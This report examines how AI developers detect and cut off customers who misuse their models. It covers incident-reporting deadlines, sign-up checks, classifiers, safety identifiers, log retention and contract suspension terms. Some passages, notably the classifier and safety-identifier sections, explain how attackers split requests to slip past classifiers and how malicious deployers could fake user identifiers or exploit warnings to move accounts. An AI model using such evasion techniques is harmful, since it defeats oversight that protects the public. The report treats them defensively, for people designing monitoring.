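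The public has little way of checking whether developers report on time, because California and New York both exempt the incident reports from their public-records laws. California's first summary of the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due a year later.

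| Rule | Clock starts when | First report due | Does a deployer's misuse count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (enforcement of the underlying duty since August 2026) | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably, if the harm is serious |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little practical effect before December 2027) | The provider, or in some cases the organisation using the product, becomes aware of the incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Only for high-risk products |
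| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Rarely; the harm must be catastrophic |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Rarely; the harm must be catastrophic |

### The older model: breach notification

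Legislators had years of experience with reporting deadlines before they wrote any for AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires an organisation to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach. The organisation doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. European data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, so it can investigate briefly before the 72 hours start.

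The 72-hour deadline applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. A developer that sells API access to businesses is usually a processor for the personal data in their prompts. If someone steals those prompts from the developer's servers, the developer must tell the affected business, whose 72 hours normally start when it learns of the theft.

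This arrangement can add days without anyone missing a deadline, but regulators have set limits on it. In December 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter's Dublin company €450,000 over a breach that its American parent, acting as its processor, had found first. The parent's lawyers concluded on 3 January 2019 that the breach was reportable. The Dublin company learned of it on 7 January and notified the regulator the next day. The commission decided that the Dublin company should have known by 3 January, because the delay came from a failure in the group's own procedures. A regulator might be more forgiving of a deployer, since it and the developer are separate companies, but a deployer that never arranged for the developer to warn it promptly would be in a weak position.

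GDPR seldom requires a developer to report a customer's misuse. If a customer uses a model to break into a bank, the leaked personal data is the bank's, so the bank must report the breach. The developer may have the best evidence of how the attack worked but have no duty under GDPR to tell anyone.

Two newer EU laws split reporting into stages. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive for important sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notification. The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices, and its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. A maker has 24 hours to give early warning of a flaw that attackers are exploiting, and 72 hours to send details. The final report is due 14 days after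 a fix becomes available.

Staged reports suit misuse cases because a company often knows something is wrong days before it knows what happened, but they require companies to file more documents. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal through which companies could file under several EU laws at once. The same proposal would extend the GDPR reporting deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. This bill was separate from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026.

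A reporting deadline can do little about slow detection, as figures from before GDPR show. Redscan, a security company, used a freedom-of-information request to obtain about 180 breach reports that the UK's data protection regulator had handled in the year to April 2018. The businesses took an average of 60 days to discover a breach and another 21 to report it. Fewer than a quarter reported within 72 hours.

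If all the businesses had reported three days after discovering their breaches, the average time from breach to report would have fallen 22 percent, from 81 days to 63. The average of 60 days from breach to discovery would not have changed. One business took 1,320 days to notice its breach, which adds about seven days to the average, so a typical case was shorter. The sample also leaves out breaches that businesses never discovered or never reported.

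*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012), a peer-reviewed study of a related problem, found even longer delays. It searched data from 11 million computers for attacks that exploited software flaws that no one had yet publicly disclosed. Those attacks lasted 312 days on average. They were unusually hard to spot because defenders didn't know the flaws existed.

Neither figure applies directly to AI developers. A developer can inspect the requests that reach its API, so it should detect misuse faster than a company that doesn't know where to look. But the damage happens on someone else's computers, so the developer may see suspicious requests and never learn that they led to a serious incident.

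### One attack and all its deadlines

Suppose a software company in Germany sells an AI agent that maintains its customers' servers. The agent runs on the customers' machines and sends requests to a developer's model through an API. On 3 May 2027 a criminal exploits a flaw in the agent, takes control of it at a large hospital and starts copying patient records.

The hospital discovers the theft at 9 am on Monday 14 June and tells the software company the next day. At 3 pm on 15 June the company confirms that the attacker got in through its agent. The company doesn't tell the developer until the morning of 18 June. The developer's staff match the attacker's requests within hours and find that the same person controls the agent at three other customers. That afternoon they block the identifiers of all four customers.

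| Due in 2027 | Who must report | Rule | What started the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June, 9 am | Hospital, early warning | NIS2, 24 hours | Discovery on 14 June |
| 16 June, 3 pm | Deployer, early warning | Cyber Resilience Act, 24 hours | Confirmation of the exploited flaw on 15 June |
| 17 June, 9 am | Hospital, two reports | NIS2 and GDPR, 72 hours | Discovery on 14 June |
| 18 June, 3 pm | Deployer, details | Cyber Resilience Act, 72 hours | Confirmation on 15 June |
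| 23 June | Developer, initial report | EU code, 5 days | Match with its model's traffic on 18 June |
| 6 July | Deployer, final report | Cyber Resilience Act, 14 days | Release of a fix on 22 June |
| 17 July | Hospital, final report | NIS2, one month | Its notification on 17 June |
| 21 July | Developer, update | EU code, four weeks | Its initial report on 23 June |
| 28 September | Developer, final report | EU code, 60 days | Resolution on 30 July |

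New York and California would receive no report, because the harm is far below their thresholds and the criminal was directing the agent. If the agent had acted unsupervised and caused more than $1 billion in damage, the developer's report would have been due on 21 June in New York and on 3 July in California. Article 73 wouldn't apply, because the high-risk rules don't start until December and a server-maintenance agent probably isn't high-risk anyway. If the attack had done serious and irreversible damage to the hospital's operations, and the hospital counted as critical infrastructure, the developer's report would have been due under the EU code on 20 June, a Sunday.

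The misuse lasted 46 days. Nobody noticed it for the first 42, and the remaining four could have been cut to one. By the morning of 18 June, the hospital and the software company had owed the authorities four reports, but the rules requiring those reports did not require either of them to tell the developer, which could block the attacker at all four customers at once. A contract can add that requirement, as Anthropic's Bedrock terms partly do by requiring prompt notice of a compromised account. A 24-hour limit in such a clause would probably have protected the three other customers sooner than any of the deadlines in the table.

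### How reporting helps or delays a cut-off

A developer with enough evidence to report an incident will often have enough to suspend the customer. To describe the chain of events and the model's role in an early report, staff must trace the requests to an account, which they must also do to suspend the right customer. Some contracts, such as Anthropic's terms on Bedrock, also allow suspension on a reasonable belief, much the same standard that starts New York's 72-hour reporting period.

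A report can also bring in someone with more power or information than the developer. Under Article 73, the national authority must take appropriate measures, which can include action against the product, within seven days of receiving a report. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), New York's office may pass a report to other government bodies. Police who have seen the same attacker elsewhere might identify a second account that the developer would have missed.

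Lawyers preparing the report need the same few employees who handle the cut-off, because only they can read the logs and judge what the deployer was doing. Both jobs fall in the same few days. The pressure is worst where several laws apply, since each has its own form and its own definition of an incident. A small developer could easily spend the first day deciding which authorities to notify while the deployer's API keys still work.

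Most of these laws allow a first report with few details, and developers should use that option. Article 73 allows an incomplete report followed by a complete one, New York allows amendments, and the EU code lets a developer record what it doesn't yet know. Developers can also avoid some duplicate reporting. New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own if the state has approved the federal rule and the developer has declared that it will follow it.

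Lawyers can also slow down a suspension. Once someone writes "this customer is attacking hospitals" in an internal message, the company has a record of when it knew. A cautious legal department may prefer that staff keep investigating, which delays any suspension that depends on the investigation finishing. The EU code tries to reduce this fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with GDPR, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

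A hurried response can also damage evidence. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Disabling a deployer's key shouldn't breach that rule, because the model and its settings stay the same. Retraining the model or overwriting its filters might, so the provider should save a copy and notify the authorities before it does either. It should also keep the relevant logs, because it can't complete the report without them.

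For these reasons, a developer should normally suspend access first and write the report afterwards. It can reverse a mistaken suspension within minutes, and even the shortest of these deadlines leaves 24 hours for the report. The main exception is when the police ask the developer to leave an account running while they identify its owner. Even then, the developer can often restrict what the account can do.

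## Monitoring that makes a fast cut-off possible

A developer can suspend a customer quickly only if it knows that misuse is happening, which account it comes from, and whether the deployer or one of its users is responsible. No single tool provides all this information. A filter can detect a request for malware without identifying who wrote it, and verifying a customer's name does not show what its users are doing. Developers therefore combine several tools, some of which work before misuse starts and some only long afterwards.

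### Checks at sign-up

Know-your-customer checks verify who a customer is and what it plans to do, before or after it gets access. At sign-up, they give the developer a name to match against later complaints and a stated purpose to compare with the customer's traffic. If a customer registers as a maker of accounting software and then sends thousands of requests asking the model to speak as a teddy bear, the developer has a reason to question the customer.

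For ordinary API access, these checks can be very light. In March 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published a test in which it signed up with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. It registered under a name that indicated its purpose, "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Four of the companies asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number, Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG would use its models and whether the product was for minors.

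PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes on each. The three were Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewrite of an NBC News article. Anthropic's question therefore didn't stop PIRG from building the chatbot, but it may not have been meant to, because Anthropic allows products for children if the deployer adds safeguards. But according to the same article, people who registered as individuals rather than organisations were never shown Anthropic's extra terms for products aimed at minors.

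The test showed how little developers ask at sign-up, but because the toy was simulated, it couldn't show whether they would have noticed a real one after weeks of traffic. OpenAI replied that it runs classifiers and acts against companies that break its rules. But PIRG also found five toys on sale whose makers claimed to use Google's models, although Google forbids their use in products aimed at under-18s. Some toymakers' claims about which models they used were doubtful, since a few misspelled the names of OpenAI's products. If Google had asked customers at sign-up what they planned to use its models for, it would at least have had some names to check. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Landymore that an AI company should want a list of everyone who has said they are making a product for children.

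A dishonest customer can get past a sign-up check by lying about its purpose or registering under another name. Landymore suggests that the toymaker FoloToy may have registered under another name after OpenAI banned it, because it still claimed to offer OpenAI's models. Stricter identity checks would make this harder, but they wouldn't help against an honest company whose users misuse the models.

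Developers vet customers more closely before giving them access to the most dangerous capabilities. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, only approved partners can use Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has a special access programme for life-science researchers who need a less restricted model. Checking every small customer this thoroughly would be slow and expensive, and most of them are harmless. A developer could instead ask all customers what they plan to use the model for, and verify identity only when the answer, the volume of traffic or the capability requested suggests a higher risk.

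Deployers can also check their own users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises them to make users register and log in, and says that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. According to PIRG, OpenAI itself asked new business customers for little more than an email address and a credit card.

The EU AI Office's information requests of August 2026 asked developers how they monitor usage after release, according to *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless. Asking about monitoring doesn't oblige developers to verify customers' identities, but California's AB 621 gives them a more concrete reason to do so, because a company that can't recognise a returning customer may keep supplying a deepfake service after the 30 days are up.

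### Separate keys for separate products

Every API request carries a key, a secret string of characters tied to the customer's account. The developer therefore knows from the first request which account to charge, but it doesn't automatically know which of the customer's products sent the request.

Giving each product its own project and key easily solves this problem. If a company uses one key for both a homework helper and a customer-service bot, abuse of the homework helper looks like abuse by the whole company, and disabling the key takes down both products. With two keys, the developer can immediately see which product the bad traffic comes from and stop it without affecting the other. Google already investigates at the project level. Its *Abuse monitoring* policy for the Gemini API allows staff to review a project that consistently shows suspicious activity.

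This method fails when a key is stolen, because the criminal's requests look like the deployer's. OpenAI tells customers to revoke exposed keys promptly, but a customer has to notice the theft first. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved stolen business credentials, and that such cases are difficult to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. If the key of a company that makes hospital scheduling software starts being used for requests about breaking into networks, the change is obvious only to someone who knows how that key is normally used.

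### Classifiers that score requests

A classifier is a program that scores a request or a model's answer for signs of forbidden use. It works almost immediately, so it is the only one of these tools that can stop a harmful answer before anyone reads it. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, and a customer whose requests repeatedly reach high levels gets a warning and can eventually lose access. OpenAI may also hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and the user receives nothing if the answer fails them. Google scans Gemini API traffic for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content.

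The main difficulty is that misuse is rare. Suppose a deployer's product sends a million requests a day on behalf of 200,000 users. One user sends 100 abusive requests, and everybody else is honest. The classifier catches 90 percent of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It therefore flags 90 abusive requests and about 1,000 innocent ones, so roughly 92 percent of its flags are false alarms. The rates are invented, but any classifier faces this problem when nearly all the traffic is innocent. A developer that suspended accounts after a single flag would mostly suspend honest customers.

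A classifier can also lack the context that makes a request harmful. Instructions for lighting a match are fine for an adult who is going camping but alarming when a talking teddy bear gives them to a five-year-old. The words may be the same, so the classifier may be unable to distinguish the two cases unless the deployer's instructions mention that the product is for children.

Deployers can run their own filters, and they have the advantage of knowing their audience. OpenAI offers a free moderation tool for this purpose. But Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that FoloToy told PIRG it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters. A developer can't assume that a customer's filter works.

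Determined attackers get past classifiers by splitting a task into parts that look innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. An ordinary security employee could have either conversation, but together they may be preparation for an attack. A classifier that scores each request separately can't detect that they are related.

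### Safety identifiers

Safety identifiers let the developer make that connection for a single end user. In the example with 200,000 users, the abuser gets 90 flags in a day, while the 1,000 false alarms are spread among everyone else. If the false alarms fell at random, only two or three honest users would get more than one. In practice, some honest users, such as a security researcher or a nurse who often asks about overdoses, set off classifiers repeatedly. Someone may still have to look at the requests, but only for a handful of users instead of a thousand.

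The distribution of flags also suggests who is responsible. If nearly all of them belong to one identifier, the deployer probably has one bad user. If they are spread across most of the identifiers, the problem is probably the product, which was either built for the abuse or has poor controls. If a deployer's requests normally include identifiers, a sudden burst of flagged requests without them could mean that someone has stolen a key. A developer can draw these inferences within hours if the traffic is heavy enough.

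OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them outside the special cybersecurity checks. An identifier also doesn't carry over from one OpenAI interface to another, so a deployer that adds voice to a text product has to send it again through the voice interface. For people who try a product without logging in, OpenAI accepts an identifier for the session, and an abuser could presumably get a new one by starting a new session.

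When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks all later GPT-5 requests under that user's identifier. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. If it blocks the nurse by mistake, the deployer can presumably restore her access only by giving her a new identifier, which the deployer must refuse to do for a real offender.

A malicious deployer can defeat user identifiers because it assigns them. It could attach a new identifier to every request so that one criminal looks like thousands of people, or blame invented users for its own conduct. The developer may notice if hardly any of a product's supposed users come back. Identifiers work best when the deployer is honest but careless or compromised, and a developer shouldn't treat them as proof that a user was to blame.

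### Stored logs and human review

The developer's staff can read stored logs to see what happened. The logs can include the hidden instructions that a deployer sends with its users' messages, which are often the best evidence of who is responsible. A deployer that instructed the model to undress people in photographs can't blame its users. Reading logs is slower than scoring requests, but it lets staff correct the classifier's mistakes before an innocent customer loses access.

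Retention periods vary even within one company. The table draws on OpenAI's *Your data*, the Anthropic and Gemini API policies already mentioned, and Google's separate rules for its cloud customers.

| Service | What the developer may keep | For how long | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | Approved customers can have their content left out |
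| Anthropic's most capable models | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days, or longer for a safety investigation | Some customers temporarily have zero data retention |
| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, added context and answers | 55 days | None listed |
| Most of Google's own models on Google Cloud | Prompts from activity that its classifiers find suspicious | Up to 90 days | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default |

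These periods limit how far back an investigation can go. In the earlier example of a deployer that wrote extortion messages, the misuse began on 1 March and the developer noticed it on 12 April. A 30-day log would reach back only to 13 March, so evidence from the first 12 days would be gone. A 55-day log would cover the whole period. A developer that keeps logs for 30 days should therefore save the relevant ones as soon as it suspects misuse, because another day of evidence is deleted each day it waits. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both allow them to save logs in this way.

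Google's exemption for cloud customers with a master agreement is probably the largest gap in the table. By default, Google logs none of these customers' prompts to its ordinary models for abuse monitoring, so it has to rely on its classifiers and on whatever the customers choose to tell it. These are presumably its bigger customers, and a big deployer can have millions of end users.

### Zero data retention

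Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI grants this only to customers it approves, and makes them responsible for whether their users follow its policies.

Under this arrangement, the developer has to decide whether to block a request as it arrives, on the basis of one exchange, because its staff cannot read it later. In the classifier example, a developer with logs could let the 1,090 flagged requests through and have staff read them afterwards. A developer without logs can block all of them, which stops 90 abusive requests but also about 1,000 honest ones, or it can raise the classifier's threshold and let some of the abuse through.

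OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that when the company doesn't store a customer's requests, its systems still tell it what type of risky activity they have found. It can presumably count these signals and suspend a customer that produces too many. But it can't reread the requests to learn whether the customer is a criminal or a security firm testing its clients' networks, so the customer has to provide the evidence in an appeal. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with zero data retention.

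OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing first, and can then store and read the content that its classifiers flag. A compromised deployer would probably welcome the warning, but a malicious one could use it to move to another account or another company's model before any logging starts.

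In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its newest models. It introduced a 30-day minimum retention period with Claude Fable 5 so that it could look for patterns across sessions and accounts. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that it expected the rule to be unpopular and that the rule could damage its business if competitors didn't follow.

OpenAI didn't follow, and that month it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests. The content stays in the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of a problem, while the customer gets the full alert. Anthropic has since announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which is due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. It analyses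 a rolling window of traffic that can stay in the customer's cloud account.

The two systems differ in who receives the warning. OpenAI gets a limited signal that it can use to decide on enforcement, while Anthropic's system sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff take over without anyone at Anthropic having to review them. This works well when a bank's credentials are stolen, since the bank can replace its keys within minutes, but poorly when the customer itself is malicious, since the flags would only alert it that its activity had been noticed. Anthropic says that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with zero data retention, so it has some way to detect a malicious one, but the flagging system suits companies that it already has good reason to trust.

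### Objections to closer monitoring

Many businesses have good reasons not to let a developer store their data. Anthropic designed its new system with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries. These customers said that whenever another company holds their data, they have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see particular material, such as privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. A developer's reviewer who opened a flagged request could break those rules even if the request turned out to be harmless.

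Trade secrets raise a similar problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article adds that attackers can steal stored data and courts can demand it. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never held their data.

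Anthropic responds that it never trains on business data without explicit permission and stores it only because detection requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that automated review in storage the customer controls removes most of the risk. In an August article, DeepLearning.AI objected that even if employees can't see the data, the company's software still has to unlock and read it. It also criticized both companies for not publishing an independent audit or defining exactly what counts as unsafe. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, which may answer some questions about how its system works but isn't an audit.

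The privacy objection is strongest where a company's own employees use the model on confidential work, since the company knows who they are and can discipline them. It is weaker for a public app, where the deployer may know only its users' email addresses and the people harmed are often outsiders who never agreed to anything. Anthropic makes roughly this distinction in its temporary arrangement, which offers zero data retention to eligible customers for their internal business applications. Companies that build products on Claude can extend it only to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

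### Reports from outsiders

Researchers, journalists and victims see what a product does to people, which the developer often can't. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG reported that FoloToy's teddy bear had explained how to light matches and talked about sex, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). But outsiders are slow, because they have to come across the product, test it and find someone at the developer who will listen. By then the product may have been on sale for months.

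The Alilo Smart AI Bunny shows how tracing can fail even when the evidence of harm is clear. In December 2025, PIRG tested this toy for children aged three and up. The conversation began with *Peppa Pig*, and after about twenty minutes the toy was discussing sexual fetishes. NBC News also tested the bunny for *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. According to its packaging and manual, the toy used ChatGPT. But *AI toys for kids* (2025), a blog post that quotes NBC News' reporting, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the broadcaster Alilo wasn't a customer. OpenAI said it was investigating and would act if Alilo was using its services in breach of its terms.

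The packaging may have been wrong. Alilo may also have used OpenAI's models through a reseller, a contractor that wrote the toy's software, or an account registered to someone else. It could also have used them through Microsoft's cloud, where OpenAI doesn't receive the prompts. Searching the customer list for "Alilo" would show only whether there is an account under that name, and the developer can't cut off access until it finds the right account.

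A developer in this position can buy the toy, say an unusual sentence to it, and search the developer's own logs for that sentence, as with the test picture in the deepfake example. If there is no match, the toy may run on another company's model, or its requests may pass through a cloud host or a customer with zero data retention. An outsider can make the same search possible by recording the exact words and time of each test and sending them to the developer promptly. If a research group shares these details only when it publishes two months later, a 30-day log of its conversations will already be gone.

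## Warning, suspending and switching off a deployer

Once staff have traced misuse to an account, they can usually block it quickly. Their right to do so immediately depends on the contract, but the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually allow it. Deciding how much to switch off is harder, because a block that stops one abuser can also cut off thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

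### What the contracts allow

Standard terms, like Anthropic's on Bedrock, usually require the developer to give a customer time to fix a breach, typically 30 days, before ending the contract over it, but they let the developer suspend access the same day for any reason the contract lists.

OpenAI's business terms of late 2023 gave the company more freedom than that. Either side could terminate if the other left a material breach uncured for 30 days. But OpenAI could suspend a customer or a single end user, or terminate the contract, without that wait. It could do so if the law required it, to prevent a credible risk of harm, or for repeated or material violations of its policies. OpenAI promised only "reasonable efforts" to notify the customer and let it resolve the problem first, which left room to skip the warning when it would help a criminal.

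Anthropic's commercial terms for its own API, as they stood in 2025, closely resemble those Bedrock terms. They also let Anthropic end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. A developer with suspicions but little proof can therefore drop a customer within a month. Giving 30 days' notice would meet California's 30-day deadline for deepfake services only if the developer gave it on the day the evidence arrived.

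Whether Google must warn a customer before suspending access to a Gemini model depends on how the customer reaches the model. Under the general terms for its APIs, which cover the Gemini API, Google can suspend a customer without notice if it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the terms. Under its standard cloud terms, Google must first ask a customer to correct a violation of the usage policy, and may suspend service if the customer hasn't done so within 24 hours. It can skip the wait in some circumstances, such as when it suspects that an outsider has broken into the account.

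| Terms | When the developer may suspend at once | Notice and time to cure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business terms (late 2023) | Legal requirement, credible risk of harm, or repeated or material policy violations | Reasonable efforts to give notice; 30 days to cure before ordinary termination |
| Anthropic, commercial terms (2025) | Reasonable belief that the customer or a user is breaking the usage rules, among other grounds | Reasonable efforts to give notice; 30 days to cure before termination for breach |
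| Google, general API terms | Reasonable belief that the customer is breaking the terms | None |
| Google Cloud, standard terms | Suspected intrusion, danger to the service or other customers, or legal requirement, among other grounds | 24 hours to correct a policy violation; 30 days to cure before termination for breach |

All three companies hold the deployer responsible for how its end users behave. Anthropic also requires customers to answer reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the model. To comply, a deployer needs terms with its own users that let it suspend a user immediately, pass relevant information to the developer, and refuse to let a banned user back in.

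A deployer that sells to other businesses can easily promise its customers more notice than the developer gives it. If it has promised each customer 30 days' notice before any interruption, and the developer asks it to block one of them today, it must either break its promise to that customer or risk losing access to the model for all of them. It can avoid this problem by making its own notice periods no longer than the ones the developer gives it.

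### Parler and the 30-day cure clause

A deployer might argue that a right to suspend immediately makes the cure period meaningless. Parler, a social network popular with the American right, tried a version of this argument in *Parler v. Amazon Web Services* (2021). In the weeks around the 6 January attack on the US Capitol, AWS, which hosted Parler, reported to it 98 posts that AWS said encouraged violence. On Saturday 9 January, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account late the next day. Parler sued on Monday and asked a federal court in Seattle to order AWS to restore service.

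One clause in AWS's contract let either side terminate if the other failed to cure a material breach within 30 days. A second let AWS suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer was in breach, and a third let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. Parler relied on the first clause and said that AWS owed it 30 days.

Judge Barbara Rothstein refused Parler's request on 21 January. She found that the contract let AWS suspend or terminate immediately, despite the 30-day clause. She also noted that Parler hadn't denied breaking the contract.

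This was a ruling on emergency relief, not a final judgment, and it concerned web hosting. But developers' contracts have a similar structure, so a court would probably read them in much the same way. A deployer that denied any breach would have a better case than Parler had. It still might not win under terms like Anthropic's, because it would have to show that the developer had no reasonable grounds for its belief, which is harder than showing that the belief was wrong.

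Anthropic's terms have no equivalent of AWS's third clause. Anthropic can suspend a deployer at once but must normally wait out the 30 days before it ends the contract for breach. The wait makes little difference to a suspended deployer, which can't use the model during that time. A lawsuit may take too long to help even a deployer with a strong case. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host.

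### Choosing how much to switch off

The mildest step is a delay, which makes an honest user wait a few seconds. OpenAI imposes one while it runs extra checks, and advises deployers to show a loading symbol so that the product doesn't seem broken.

The developer's next step is to refuse individual requests. It can make a refusal less disruptive by sending the request to a weaker model. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request. The deployer's product keeps working, though the answer may be worse.

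Blocking an end user stops one person from using the model through that deployer. OpenAI does this with safety identifiers. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI says the current criteria cover risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so a user who writes phishing emails might not trigger this block. The criteria may change with new models.

Suspending a model for a whole organisation is much more drastic. Every product that depends on the model fails, unless the deployer has arranged a substitute. The organisation may still be able to use the developer's other models, but it loses access to those too if the developer closes its account.

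Milder steps need more information. A developer can close an account knowing only that the abuse comes from it. To block one user, it needs a reliable identifier, and to refuse only the harmful requests, it needs a classifier that can recognise them. A developer that hasn't invested in monitoring may have to choose between shutting down a whole business and doing nothing.

A developer needn't take these steps in order. If a site exists to undress people in photographs, refusing some of its requests would only help its operator learn which wording gets through, so the developer should close the account immediately. If a tutoring company's filter has failed, the developer could refuse the harmful requests and leave the lessons running while the company fixes the filter.

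### OpenAI's seven days

OpenAI has published a timetable for GPT-5 and later models. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated time limit, "usually seven days", OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5.

The seven days are a short cure period. A careless deployer could use them to find and block the users responsible and to add or repair a filter, which might take a small company most of the week. A malicious deployer would have another week to misuse the model.

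OpenAI doesn't seem obliged to wait. It also tells customers that it can limit access or block an account over suspicious activity, and its 2023 terms allowed immediate suspension to prevent harm. The seven days are therefore OpenAI's usual practice, and a deployer can't safely treat them as a right.

The timetable gives no number for "repeatedly" and doesn't cover a deployer that complies for ten days after a warning and then breaks the rules again. A deployer could exploit the timetable if it got a new seven days after every pause, so OpenAI presumably takes earlier warnings into account.

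In the earlier extortion example, staff traced the misuse on 15 April and disabled the deployer's keys on 20 April. If they had instead sent a seven-day warning on 15 April, access would have ended on 22 April, two days later than it did. If they had waited for the review panel's decision on 19 April before sending the warning, access would have ended on 26 April. Both dates are well within California's 30 days, but the deployer could have used the extra days to extort more people.

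Warnings also go to customers outside this process. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as "a notice, not an immediate suspension", and lists reasons such as spam, phishing, sharing API keys and trying to get around safety filters. Continued violations can lead to further restrictions or permanent deactivation, but the page sets no time limit.

### A different seven days for cybersecurity models

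OpenAI reverses the order for models that it rates "High" or "Critical" in cybersecurity, which include GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access while it reviews the activity. Here the restriction itself lasts seven days, so a deployer that confuses the two processes might think it has a week to respond when it has already lost access.

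*Cybersecurity checks* mentions human review and warnings only for cases where OpenAI uses a safety identifier to restrict a single user. A deployer that sends no identifiers could therefore lose access to the model for all its users, and lose it sooner.

OpenAI can also reject individual suspicious requests from customers with zero data retention, and the error can arrive after part of an answer has reached the user. Software that expects complete answers might save half a program or act on half an instruction, so the deployer should test how its product handles an interruption.

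Deployers can also reduce the chance that OpenAI will need to intervene. OpenAI recommends that software able to take sensitive security actions check each proposed action against what the client has authorised, and refuse to act if no one is available to review it. Customers using GPT-6 Cyber must also list the network addresses they will send requests from, which makes a stolen key hard to use from another network.

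This faster process makes sense for hacking tools. An attacker with a capable model can do a lot of damage in a week, while a security company that loses access for that week can probably do some of its work with other software. The balance of harms would be different for a model that handles emergency calls.

### What developers have adopted since 2023

O'Brien and colleagues proposed many of these measures in *Deployment corrections*, at a time when, by their account, there was very little public work on what to do if a released model proved dangerous. Their proposal lists five kinds of restriction:

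- blocking particular users or groups;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- removing a capability or feature, for example by filtering answers;
- forbidding certain uses, such as high-stakes ones;
- shutting the model down.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to combine these restrictions to suit the danger. A filter might stop a model from giving out designs for biological weapons, while an hourly limit might be enough to slow a disinformation campaign. They also imagined a developer limiting nearly all customers but exempting emergency services and energy companies it had approved beforehand.

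By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had put much of this into practice, though there is no evidence that they took it from this paper. OpenAI blocks individual users, and Anthropic's classifiers remove particular capabilities from Fable 5. Both companies limit their most capable cybersecurity models to approved customers. They also reserve the right to suspend access in their contracts, which addresses the paper's recommendation that developers agree on restrictions with customers in advance. In June 2026 Anthropic also shut down two models completely.

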